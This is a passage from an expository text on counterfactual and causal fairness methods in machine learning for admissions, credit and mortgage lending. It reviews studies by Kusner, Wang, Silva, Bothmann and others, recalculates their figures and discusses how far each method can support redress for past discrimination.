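Compared with the full rule, the error rose by about 6 per cent under Fair K and 5 per cent under Fair Add. Some of this increase may not be a fault. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias first-year grades too, so a rule that corrects for the bias should disagree with those grades to some extent. To test fairness, they generated artificial students from the fitted knowledge model, changed their race or sex, and checked whether the predictions changed. The full and unaware predictions changed with race but hardly at all with sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the fitted model. Fair K was bound to pass this test, which assumed that its causal model was true, so the result is limited evidence of fairness. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same data.

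Fair Add also removes the whole average difference between groups, whatever caused it. For the ten loan applicants, it would close the entire $20,000 gap in savings, including the $5,000 that the past policy did not cause. The basic form of counterfactual fairness is therefore a counterfactual target only if every effect of group membership counts as a wrong.

In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues describe a variant that lets the designer remove only the effects of group membership that run through causal paths the designer considers unfair, known as path-specific effects. Their example comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women more often applied to courses that rejected most applicants. The data cannot show whether a choice was free, but if the university regards this one as free, its rule may leave the choice of course as it is and correct only for other effects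 of sex. The $5,000 in the savings example could be left in place in the same way.

### Three applicants

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, use the same criterion and call it affirmative action. They simulate a university with 5,000 past applicants and an admissions committee that favours men. Three equations produce the data:

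- Sex, s, is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, with equal probability.
- The test score is a = 100ε + 2s, where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. Scores cannot exceed 100.
- The probability of admission is σ(−1 + 2a + s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

The published probabilities follow from these equations only if the last one uses the score divided by 100. Otherwise almost everyone would get in. With that change, being male adds 2 points to a person's test score, but the committee also favours men as if they had scored 50 points more. The committee's prejudice is therefore a far bigger obstacle for women than the lack of test preparation.

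Three new people then apply. Applicant A is a woman who scored 85, applicant B is a man who also scored 85, and applicant C is a woman who scored 65. An ordinary machine learning program trained on past decisions reproduces the committee's prejudice, giving A a 67 per cent chance of admission and B an 84 per cent chance.

The equal-opportunity predictor keeps the score fixed and removes the influence of sex. It averages the chances the committee would give a woman and a man with that score, weighting them by the shares of women and men in the population. A and B have the same score, so they get the same chance. With equal numbers of women and men, the average of 0.67 and 0.84 is 0.755, but Wang and colleagues print 0.77. Rounding does not explain the difference, because the equations give 0.757. A population with about 55 per cent men would produce the printed figure, but they state that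 theirs has equal numbers. The error is small and does not affect the comparison between A and B.

The affirmative-action predictor then corrects the score. A would have scored 87 as a man, so the predictor averages the equal-opportunity chances for 85 and 87. B would have scored 83 as a woman, so it averages the chances for 85 and 83.

| Applicant | Imitating the committee | Equal opportunity, as printed | Equal opportunity, recalculated | Affirmative action, as printed | Affirmative action, recalculated |
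|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (woman, 85) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.757 | 0.78 | 0.760 |
| B (man, 85) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.757 | 0.76 | 0.753 |
| C (woman, 65) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.680 | 0.70 | 0.684 |

Almost all of A's gain comes from the equal-opportunity step, because the committee's prejudice amounts to 50 points and the gap in test scores is only 2. If committees were fair but schools were not, most of the gain would come from the second step.

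The correction raises A's chance and lowers B's, even though without the unequal preparation A would have scored 87 and B would still have scored 85. When places are limited, only the comparison between applicants matters, and a woman with 85 ranks level with a man with 87 whether the university averages or adjusts only women's scores. Averaging is more practical because the university admits the same number of people as before.

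### Tests on income, credit and reoffending

Wang and colleagues also tried the predictors on three real data sets. The task in the first is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and in the second, whether a German borrower is a good credit risk. The third comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Higher figures mean better predictions, but the COMPAS figures use a different scale because COMPAS risk scores are not yes-or-no outcomes.

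| Data | Ordinary predictor | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action | Kusner and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78.6 | 77.4 | 77.1 | 75.1 |
| Credit | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| COMPAS scores | 28.0 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |

On the income data, the ordinary predictor rated people's chance of a high income an average of 16.2 percentage points higher as members of the advantaged group than as members of the disadvantaged one. Equal opportunity reduced this difference only to 14.1 points, because most of it arose through education and other recorded characteristics. Affirmative action removed the difference entirely, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and had to favour members of the disadvantaged group by 9.1 points over otherwise identical people.

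Wang and colleagues' predictor lost less accuracy than Kusner and colleagues' method on two of the three data sets, because it starts from a model that uses all the recorded attributes. Wang and colleagues also reduced the group difference to zero, but this result is less informative because they calculated the difference with the same causal model that they used to build the predictor. The COMPAS result is also narrow, since the programs learned to predict the scores that COMPAS gave people, and nobody checked the predictions against whether those people reoffended.

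### Staying close to the old committee

Wang and colleagues prove that both of their predictors are optimal, but only in limited senses. Among all rules that treat men and women with the same score alike, the equal-opportunity predictor stays closest, on average, to the program that imitates the committee. The theorem about affirmative action is weaker. It guarantees only that the affirmative-action predictor admits the same overall share of applicants as the equal-opportunity predictor. If that share is 20 per cent, a lottery that gave everyone a 20 per cent chance would also match it and would be counterfactually fair.

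Staying close to the committee's judgments is an odd aim for a rule meant as redress, unless the committee judged applicants well apart from one prejudice. Suppose it also gave too much credit for captaining sports teams, which more men had done, and too little for volunteer work. The equal-opportunity predictor would keep those weights. The affirmative-action predictor could adjust the number of captaincies for sex, but it would still rely on the committee's opinion that captaincies matter.

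Even for the one prejudice, the average is only one way to reconstruct what a fair committee would have done. A fair committee might have treated women as the actual committee treated men, which would give A an 84 per cent chance. The Supreme Court came close to this approach in the freight case, where it judged rejected applicants by the standards the company applied to the people it hired. If a university with a fixed number of places took this approach, it would have to raise its standard for everyone.

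Ricardo Silva, one of the four proposers of counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that a university that believes its past decisions were biased should not emulate them, even in a corrected form. Silva says it should instead predict how well students will do and then choose among them by an open rule. Wang and colleagues mention that their method could predict first-year grades instead of the committee's decisions. This would be an improvement, though a university would still need to ask whether the grades themselves are fair.

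Like the borrower in the savings example, a student admitted on a corrected prediction may still face the disadvantage that the prediction leaves out. To address this, Silva suggests that the university first use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the corrected one. He also argues that institutions should bear more of the burden when a student fails, for example by making it easy to transfer to another programme.

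### Is it just demographic parity?

If the correction removes every difference between groups, a university could skip the causal modelling and equalise admission rates instead. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two approaches are nearly equivalent. A counterfactually fair rule relies on hidden factors that group membership does not influence. If those factors have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and the rule satisfies demographic parity. For the converse, they take any rule that satisfies parity and define its output as the hidden factor. That output has the same distribution in every group, and a rule that returns it gives the same answer whatever the person's group.

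Silva accepts the first argument only for the basic version of the criterion. If the university lets its rule use the choice of course, as in the Berkeley example, the rule can be fair in the path-specific sense even if admission rates differ. He rejects the converse entirely, because calling a number a hidden factor does not make it one.

His counterexample is a rule that scores applicants by how far they are above or below their own group's average, in units of the group's spread. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, this rule satisfies parity. But suppose a woman scores near the top of the women because she went to an excellent girls' school, and that had she been a boy, she would have gone to an ordinary school and scored near the men's average. The rule would then rate her much lower as a man, so it is not counterfactually fair to her. Whether such cases exist depends on how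 people's actual scores relate to the scores they would have had in the other group. Nobody has both scores, so even a perfect experiment could not determine whether such cases exist.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming in their simulation that every man gains exactly 2 points. Nobody's rank within a group would therefore change, and parity and counterfactual fairness almost coincide. In reality, some women may have lost 10 points to poor preparation and others none.

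Rosenblatt and Witter cite a proof by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. The same work shows how causal constraints can waste value. Rosenblatt and Witter's own theorem applies when the designer may choose the model afterwards. It is nearly useless for redress, because a university that wants to correct a wrong cannot choose an account of the past to suit its rule. But they are right that the basic version of counterfactual fairness, under the usual assumptions, leads to equal admission rates. A university that adopts it should therefore expect people to judge it as a policy of parity.

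They also repeated the law school experiment with two simple methods that put every group's predictions on the same scale. The errors were 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for the knowledge model, 0.908 for the subtraction method and 0.881 for a rule with no fairness constraint. The subtraction method was more accurate than the two simple methods, but its predictions still differed clearly between groups, because subtracting averages does not make two distributions identical.

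The methods disagreed more about individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men by predicted grade, and the order changed greatly from one causal method to another. They propose that a fair rule should keep the order within each group, so that whoever did better under unfair conditions still comes out ahead. Silva replies that the data are noisy and that methods using different information will naturally rank people differently. Redress gives another reason to reject the proposal, because a correct remedy may have to reverse the order of two people if a past wrong harmed the lower-ranked one much more.

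The relationship between actual and alternative scores cannot be determined from the data, so Silva recommends calculating the range of answers that the data allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for a score of the risk of reoffending, separating the direct influence of race from its influence through a person's prior record. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but it shows a decision-maker how much of a proposed correction depends on assumptions.

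Who applies also creates uncertainty. Silva discusses an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a disability halves the time a person can study. Anyone who applies to law school with this disability is probably exceptional, but the correction treats them as average because it compares them with other disabled applicants, who are exceptional too. Silva answers that if the disability can only lower scores, a counterfactually fair rule will never place a disabled applicant below a non-disabled one with the same score, though it might place them level. If the two groups of applicants have the same average score, subtracting the averages corrects nothing. To do better, the university would need to know about people who never applied, as the Court did in the freight case.

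### Can a model change a person's race?

All these methods assume that an applicant could have belonged to another group and remained recognisably the same person. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what sex and race are. Causal models require modularity, which means that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men. The standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, so that a researcher can study each separately.

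Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the arrows stand for separate mechanisms. Comparing sex with religion, they argue that Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of being Catholic, not effects of it. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and it would make no sense to ask about the effect of Catholicism with everything else unchanged. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society.

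They add that sex discrimination would lose its special character if sex were only a physical trait. It would be irrational for a university to reject people with attached earlobes, but few people would equate this with sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. A model that ignores the social meaning of sex therefore omits what made the discrimination wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that changing a person's race in a model requires some view of what race is. Some philosophers hold that races do not exist, and others that social and political history created them. Kasirzadeh and Smart think neither view allows a programmer to switch a person's race and leave the rest alone. Treating race as a biological attribute would allow it, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated.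 They also point out that "if Nora had not been Latina" describes many possible worlds, and that nothing in the data determines which is most similar to ours. They offer designers a list of questions to answer before using counterfactuals, such as what they take race to be and whom they consulted about it.

Defenders of causal models have several replies. A researcher can change how a decision-maker perceives a person's race, for instance by putting different names on identical job applications. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this approach to Greiner and Rubin, and also describes Sen and Wasow's proposal to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of more specific things that can vary one at a time. Kusner and colleagues similarly describe a change of race as shorthand for many particular changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them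 all together. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed perception of race either. But an experimenter can find that a different name changed a decision without an agreed perception of race. The lack of agreement matters only if the experimenter claims that the name stands for everything about race.

The reply about perception works much better for equal opportunity than for affirmative action. A researcher can test whether the committee favours men by changing the sex on A's file and leaving her score at 85. But the model's calculation that she would have scored 87 as a man assumes a different life from birth, with different treatment at home and at school, so no experiment with names can test it.

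Giving up causal models altogether would also create problems. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that critics who conclude that causal models cannot represent race are also rejecting the idea of discrimination behind those experiments with names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category. These new diagrams might help people argue about which practices are wrong, but a university could not use them to work out how many points a wrong was worth.

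Someone who aims at redress can often avoid the difficulty by asking what an applicant would have scored without the wrong, rather than as a member of another group. Suppose a school system offered test preparation only to boys. A model could include hours of preparation and calculate what A would have scored with as many hours as the boys received. She remains a woman in this calculation, and her sex matters only because it determined who missed the classes. This is closer to what the courts did. They never asked how Adams would have fared as a white man, which would also have removed the effects of every other employer's prejudice.

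This solution requires records of who received preparation, which a university may not have. It also suits limited wrongs better than vast ones. Slavery and segregation helped to make racial categories what they are, so anyone modelling a world without that history cannot assume that the same groups would exist with the same meanings.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, still use counterfactuals, but without changing people's groups. Ordinary counterfactual reasoning overrides one part of the causal model, such as sex, and works out what follows. Backtracking counterfactual reasoning leaves all the equations as they are, supposes a different outcome, and works backwards to the starting conditions that could have produced it. For a rejected woman, the question becomes what, other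 than her sex, would have had to be different for her to get in.

The simplest example from Bynum and colleagues is an employer who hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. A rejected minority applicant could have got the job only with better qualifications, while a majority applicant could have got it with any. Bynum and colleagues define a person's opportunity as the range of characteristics with which that person could have obtained an outcome, and measure effort by how far those characteristics are from the person's actual ones. They can then compare opportunity and effort between groups without supposing that anyone changed group. The designer still has to supply a causal model and decide which characteristics people can change.

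Bynum and colleagues tested the idea on simulated job applicants of different ages. When qualifications were equally common in both age groups, several hiring rules gave everyone equal opportunity. When one qualification was less common in one group because of unequal circumstances earlier in life, no rule did, not even choosing at random. They conclude that in such cases the employer would have to change whatever made the qualifications unequal. Similarly, in the law school data, once they counted the entrance test score itself as part of a student's opportunity, none of their four rules gave students equal opportunity, including one that satisfied Kusner and colleagues' criterion.

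Later work has developed the mathematics. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) shows that when the hidden factors can be calculated exactly from the recorded facts, the ordinary counterfactual is always one of the backtracking solutions. *Transporting the Past* (2026) connects the method with optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

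Backtracking can show that women need to change more than men do to get into a university, but it does not estimate whom the university would have admitted if the schools had treated girls and boys alike. It therefore gives a university that wants to make amends no target for admissions.

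## Credit applications: rewriting the data as they would look without group effects

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) imagine a society where being a woman has no effect on whether an applicant repays a loan. They call it the "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world. The applicant remains a woman in this world, whereas counterfactual fairness changes the applicant's group and leaves the rest of society as it is. A bank using the FiND approach rewrites its records as they would look in that world, trains an ordinary prediction program on them, and rewrites each new application in the same way before scoring it.

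### A credit market in which sex has no effects

The proposal starts from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are equal in every respect, so someone has to decide what counts for a given task. In lending, it could be the probability of repayment. The bank also needs a decision rule, and society has to choose which attributes to protect. If society protects sex, Bothmann and colleagues count two applicants as equal when they would be equally likely to repay in the FiND world, even if one is more likely to default today.

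Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, apply the idea to German credit records using two causal graphs. In the graph of the actual world, sex and age each have arrows to the amount a person asks to borrow, to savings and to credit risk. The amount and savings each have an arrow to credit risk as well, so sex affects risk both directly and through them. The graph of the FiND world omits the three arrows from sex and keeps the other five, so savings can still vary with age but not with sex.

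Removing every group effect goes further than removing the effects of one specified wrong. Like Fair Add in the law school experiment, it would close the whole gap between the groups, here $20,000 in savings, so the bank would approve four of the five loan applicants in each. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl defend this by arguing that many laws forbid distinguishing between people by sex or race, whatever route the effect takes. They accept that the law could change to permit some routes. On their reading of current law, a bank must do more than the Supreme Court required of the freight company, which had to answer only for its own discrimination.

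### Rewriting one application

Nobody has data from the FiND world, so the bank has to estimate them. The usual method relies on an assumption that Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, state openly: a person's rank within her own group would stay the same. If a woman has more education than 60 per cent of women, they assume that as a man she would have had more than 60 per cent of men. The procedure has six steps:

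1. Draw the causal graph and order the variables so that causes come before their effects.
2. Choose a reference group, here men, whose records stay as they are.
3. Take the first variable that sex influences and find the woman's rank among women who match her on its other causes.
4. Replace her value with the value at the same rank among men who match her on those causes, using her rewritten values for any that have already changed.
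5. Repeat for each later variable. In the training records, the last of these is the outcome, such as repayment.
6. Train the prediction program on the rewritten records, leaving out sex.

For a new applicant, the bank repeats steps 3 and 4 for everything except the outcome, which it does not yet know.

Plečko and Meinshausen illustrate the procedure with a loan application in which sex affects education, and both affect salary. If a woman has education x₁ and salary x₂, her rewritten values x̃₁ and x̃₂ satisfy:

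P(education ≥ x₁ | woman) = P(education ≥ x̃₁ | man)

P(salary ≥ x₂ | education = x₁, woman) = P(salary ≥ x̃₂ | education = x̃₁, man)

Suppose a female applicant has 14 years of education and earns $38,000. Forty per cent of women have at least 14 years of education, and 40 per cent of men have at least 15, so her education becomes 15 years. Thirty per cent of women with 14 years of education earn at least $38,000, and 30 per cent of men with 15 years earn at least $50,000, so her salary becomes $50,000.

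The order matters. If the bank had compared her salary with those of men who have 14 years of education, the man at her rank might have earned $46,000. That figure would correct for lower pay at the same level of education, but not for the pay she lost by getting less education.

A bank rarely has enough applicants with exactly the same age and education to rank them. Plečko and Meinshausen use quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate the full range of salaries for people with given characteristics. Bothmann and colleagues use a quicker method. They predict the loan amount from age, separately for women and men, and record how far each person's loan is above or below the prediction. They rank a woman's difference among those of all women, find the difference at the same rank among men, and add it to the prediction for a man of her age.

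The two teams also interpret the new record differently. Plečko and Meinshausen describe it as the one the applicant would have had as a man. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker say that she remains a woman and only her circumstances change, which they think avoids the objections to switching a person's sex in a model. But both methods give her the salary of a man at the same rank, so anyone who doubts that women's and men's ranks are comparable has equal reason to doubt both.

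### Results on German credit records

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker used 800 of the 1,000 German records for training and the rest for testing. The table shows four of the people whose predictions changed most.

| Applicant | Amount requested | Rewritten amount | Small savings | Rewritten | Predicted chance of being a good risk | Same, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 22 | 1,567 | 2,095 | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.79 |
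| Woman, 20 | 1,282 | 1,597 | yes | no | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Man, 57 | 1,264 | 1,264 | no | no | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Man, 66 | 766 | 766 | no | no | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Every woman's prediction rose, and young women's rose most. Men's predictions did not change significantly on average, but some older men's fell by 4 points, even though their own records stayed the same. Their predictions fell because the program had learned from different data about women, which altered the weight it gave to age and the other variables.

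Some of the rewriting is hard to interpret. The 22-year-old asked for 1,567, but the program assesses her as if she had asked for 2,095, because men borrow more. A bank may have good reason to disregard an unjust shortage of savings, but it will presumably still lend her the amount she asked for. Savings cause a different problem, because the data record only whether they are small. All women with small savings are tied, so the method ranks them by how likely small savings are at their age. It first reclassifies those for whom small savings were most likely, regardless of how much each woman had in the bank.

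Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also tested the method in 1,000 simulations, where they knew the right answer because they had generated both worlds. The average gap between men's and women's predictions was 11.2 percentage points in the actual world and almost zero after rewriting. Plečko and Meinshausen's fairadapt software also brought the average gap close to zero, but its results varied about twice as much between simulations. The comparison favoured the newer method because its equations had the same form as those used to generate the data.

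### What the bank has to assume

The simulations started from the correct causal graph, which a bank may not have. In a further test, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker generated data in which female and male applicants differed in age, but left the link between sex and age out of the graph. Rewriting the data then reduced the gap in predictions from 17.2 points to 3.6. They drew their graph of the German records only as an illustration, without evidence that it was right.

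The bank must also have measured anything that influences both a rewritten variable and repayment. Suppose rich parents add to their children's savings and help with loan payments, but the bank has no record of parents' wealth. Among men, high savings then predict repayment partly because they indicate rich parents. When the bank raises a woman's recorded savings to the male level, it also treats her as if her parents were richer and more able to help with payments than they are.

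The assumption about ranks matters most for individuals. In the uneven version of the savings example, the policy took $37,500 from the applicant who now has $10,000. Without the policy, she would have had the second-highest savings in group B, but a method that preserves ranks leaves her last. As with the law school applicants' test scores, no data can show whether the assumption holds. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that if the graph is right and the bank removes every effect of sex, its predictions satisfy demographic parity even if the assumption about ranks is wrong. In that case, the bank can approve the right proportion of women but still turn down some who should have been approved in place of others.

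Finally, someone has to choose the reference group. If the bank raises group B's savings to group A's level, it approves four people in each group. If it lowers group A's savings to group B's level, it approves two. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker regard the two choices as equally fair, since both remove the effect of group membership, and their simulations confirmed that the choice mainly shifts everyone's predictions up or down. They recommend adapting the smaller group to the larger one because this gives more precise estimates. For redress, the history of the wrong is a better basis for the choice. If a policy took money from group B and gave nothing to group A, group A's savings are what they would have been without the policy, and only group B's need to change.

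### Do fairness and accuracy stop conflicting?

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) make the strongest claim for the FiND world, that a program there will have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity all at once. Predictive parity means that among the people who receive a favourable prediction, the same share of each group turns out to deserve it. Researchers had proved that a program cannot in general meet all three criteria unless its predictions are perfect or base rates are equal. Leininger and colleagues point out that base rates are equal in the FiND world by definition. If neither the applicants' characteristics nor their outcomes depend on race there, the program's errors cannot depend on race either.

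They make a similar argument about accuracy. In the actual world, forcing a program to give both groups the same average prediction usually makes it less accurate, because the groups' outcomes differ. In the FiND world the outcomes do not differ, so any gap the program predicts is an error, and removing it improves accuracy.

They tested both arguments on simulated credit applications with a protected attribute, age, amount, debt and risk of default. They ran 25 simulations of 10,000 applicants for each world, and rewrote the actual-world data with fairadapt and with the method of Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, which they call warping. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, of which 5.2 per cent came from Black applicants. Lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of White applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. The program used loan amount, loan purpose, debt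 relative to income, age and sex to predict whether the lender had approved the loan.

In one experiment, Leininger and colleagues trained 11 programs on actual data, each with a larger penalty than the last for differences between the groups' average predictions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. As the penalty grew, the AUC fell on actual test data but rose on FiND data and on data rewritten by either method. The changes in the mortgage data were small, partly because there were so few Black applicants.

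In another experiment, they trained programs without any penalty and tested each on data from the same world. In the table, a fairness score of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Data | Demographic parity | False positives | False negatives | Predictive parity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, actual | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Simulated, FiND | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.897 |
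| Simulated, fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.886 |
| Simulated, warping | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, actual | 0.809 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warping | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.713 |

The fairness scores rose sharply and the AUC hardly changed. But each program was given a different test, so the table does not show that a lender could switch to rewritten data without losing accuracy. For the mortgage results, the software changed the outcomes as well as the applicants' characteristics. It raised the recorded approval rate of Black applicants from 48.6 per cent to almost exactly the White rate, a net change from refusal to approval for nearly one in five of their applications. A program that predicts equal approval rates will do well when tested against outcomes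 that the software has equalised.

The experiments show that the software removes differences between groups, as its designers intended, but they cannot show that the rewritten mortgage data resemble a world without racial discrimination. A cruder method that changed randomly chosen refusals to approvals until the groups' approval rates matched would probably pass the same test. The variables did not include credit scores or employment history, and the analysis does not separate the part of the gap caused by discrimination from the rest. Leininger and colleagues say that equal base rates are justified if one presumes that past discrimination and biased data collection explain the whole difference.

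### Where the losses occur

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl hold that the FiND world is the "correct" world in which to measure a program's performance when there are protected attributes. This has some appeal for the Wisconsin data, because a program that scores well on the actual records closely agrees with the lenders, and full agreement is undesirable if the lenders discriminated. The same problem arises whenever someone has recorded the outcome wrongly.

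Repayment is different, because the bank loses money when a borrower defaults in the actual world. Suppose the predictions for the 22-year-old German applicant are her chances of repaying, and the bank earns $100 if she repays and loses $300 if she defaults. The bank breaks even if her chance of repaying is 75 per cent. At the rewritten figure of 79 per cent, it expects to gain $16 by lending to her, but if her actual chance is 58 per cent, it should expect to lose $68. A program that predicts the FiND world perfectly can therefore still lead the bank to overestimate its expected return on every such loan by $84.

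The bank, or a government that reimburses it, may still decide to make the loan because $68 is a reasonable price for putting right an injustice. But it can make that decision only if it also keeps a prediction of what will actually happen. Redefining accuracy does not remove the conflict between fairness and accuracy, since the same $68 remains as the gap between what the bank hopes to achieve and what it can afford.

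FiND accuracy is also hard to check in practice. A bank can compare an ordinary forecast with repayments a few years later, but it can never observe repayments in the FiND world. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later work to find measures of whether a rewriting is valid. In the German experiment, accuracy for women was 71 per cent for the program using actual records and 75 per cent for the one using rewritten records. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker warn against concluding that the second program is better, since part of what it predicted was their own software's output.

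### FairPFN: removing the effects without a graph

*Privilege Scores* (2025), a later paper on the FiND world, treats the need for a causal graph as the obvious drawback of causal rewriting methods. In *FairPFN* (2025), Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues try to do without one. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that takes tables of data as input. Robertson and colleagues trained it on about 1.5 million randomly generated causal models. For each one, they produced a table in which a protected attribute influenced the other variables, then cut all the attribute's outgoing connections and generated the outcomes again. They trained the network to predict these new outcomes from the original, biased table. To apply it to a new table, a user only has to specify which column is the protected attribute.

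The researchers tested FairPFN on 600 artificial data sets covering six kinds of bias, measuring prediction error and the remaining effect of the protected attribute. In 40 per cent of the data sets, no rival method did better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other, although some rivals had access to the true causal quantities. The largest failures occurred mostly in data sets with fewer than 250 people. On real law school and census data, FairPFN reduced the average effect of race on predictions to below 0.01 and stayed about as accurate as an uncorrected program. Individual predictions for law students changed by less than 0.05 when the researchers switched the student's race in a causal model. For the census data, the largest change is below 0.2 according to the main text but 0.75 according to an appendix caption.

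FairPFN works without a causal graph, but Robertson and colleagues still needed one to check it on real data, and had to assume it was right. The network was also trained only on simulated worlds in which the protected attribute had two values and no causes of its own. When the researchers gave it data with several protected attributes, or one with causes of its own, it left the bias in place, as an ordinary program would. In the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but increased the correlation between predictions and sex.

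Since many causal models can fit the same table, FairPFN in effect averages over the explanations covered in its training, giving more weight to simple ones. This may be a sensible way to deal with not knowing the causal graph, but it gives a bank no way to add what historians know about a particular policy. FairPFN is therefore much better suited to removing all group effects than to redressing just one.

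### Meeting in the middle

Matching people by rank is also the simplest case of optimal transport. For a single variable, the way to turn one group's distribution into another's with the smallest total squared distance moved is to change the lowest value in the first group to the lowest in the second, the second-lowest to the second-lowest, and so on. The reference can also be a distribution between the two groups. If the bank moved both groups in the savings example halfway, it would add $10,000 to the savings of each member of group B, subtract $10,000 from those of each member of group A, and approve three people in each group.

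Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019), in *Repairing without Retraining*, changed only the disadvantaged group's data, so that nobody else would do worse. They showed that copying the other group's data can widen the gap in false positive rates. In an invented example, the gap rose from 25.1 to 43.6 percentage points because the same characteristics implied different chances of success in the two groups. They instead searched for the data that made the gap smallest. They call the result a "counterfactual distribution", but it is not an estimate of how people would have fared had they not been wronged.

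Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, return to the middle. Their method corrects the predictions of an existing program without retraining it, which is useful for a bank that buys its scores from another company. It requires an estimate of each person's underlying ability, v, which they assume is independent of group. If f is the original prediction for a person with characteristics x in group s, the corrected one is:

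f₀(x, s) = Σ w(s′) · Q(v, s′)[F(v, s)(f(x, s))]

F gives the person's rank among members of her own group with the same ability. Q gives the prediction at that rank in each group s′, and w weights the groups by size. Suppose the original program predicts a grade of 2.9 for a woman and 3.3 for a man of the same ability and rank. With equal numbers of women and men, both receive 3.1. If 90 per cent of students are men, both receive 3.26, so averaging still involves a choice of reference, which the groups' sizes determine.

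Because ability varies continuously, the method sorts people into bands of similar ability. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the remaining unfairness and the extra error due to limited data shrink with the cube root of the number of records, so eight times as much data roughly halves them. They prove that no other method can estimate the ideal correction at a faster rate.

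They tested the method on Black and White students in the law school data. They estimated ability with either the causal model of Kusner and colleagues or a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few hidden factors. All figures in the table are relative to the uncorrected program, which scores 1.

| Ability estimate | Method | Error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall gap between groups |
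|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Neural network | Predict from ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.687 |
| Neural network | Demographic parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Generali Lince and colleagues | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.769 |

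When the causal model estimated ability, the new method was almost as accurate as demographic parity and left about a tenth as much unfairness between students of equal ability. It was also more accurate than predicting from ability alone. Changing the estimate of ability made a much larger difference than changing the method. With the causal model, the correction removed almost the entire gap between Black and White students, but with the neural network it left more than three-quarters of it. The neural network's estimate presumably still contained much of the difference between the groups, which the method then treated as a difference in ability and preserved.

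## Mortgages after redlining: estimating the harm of a policy and the cost of repair

Methods that rewrite credit data usually remove every difference caused by group membership. A researcher can instead try to estimate how much one documented policy harmed people. American housing suits this approach because in the 1930s a federal agency mapped the neighbourhoods it considered bad risks, and the maps have survived.

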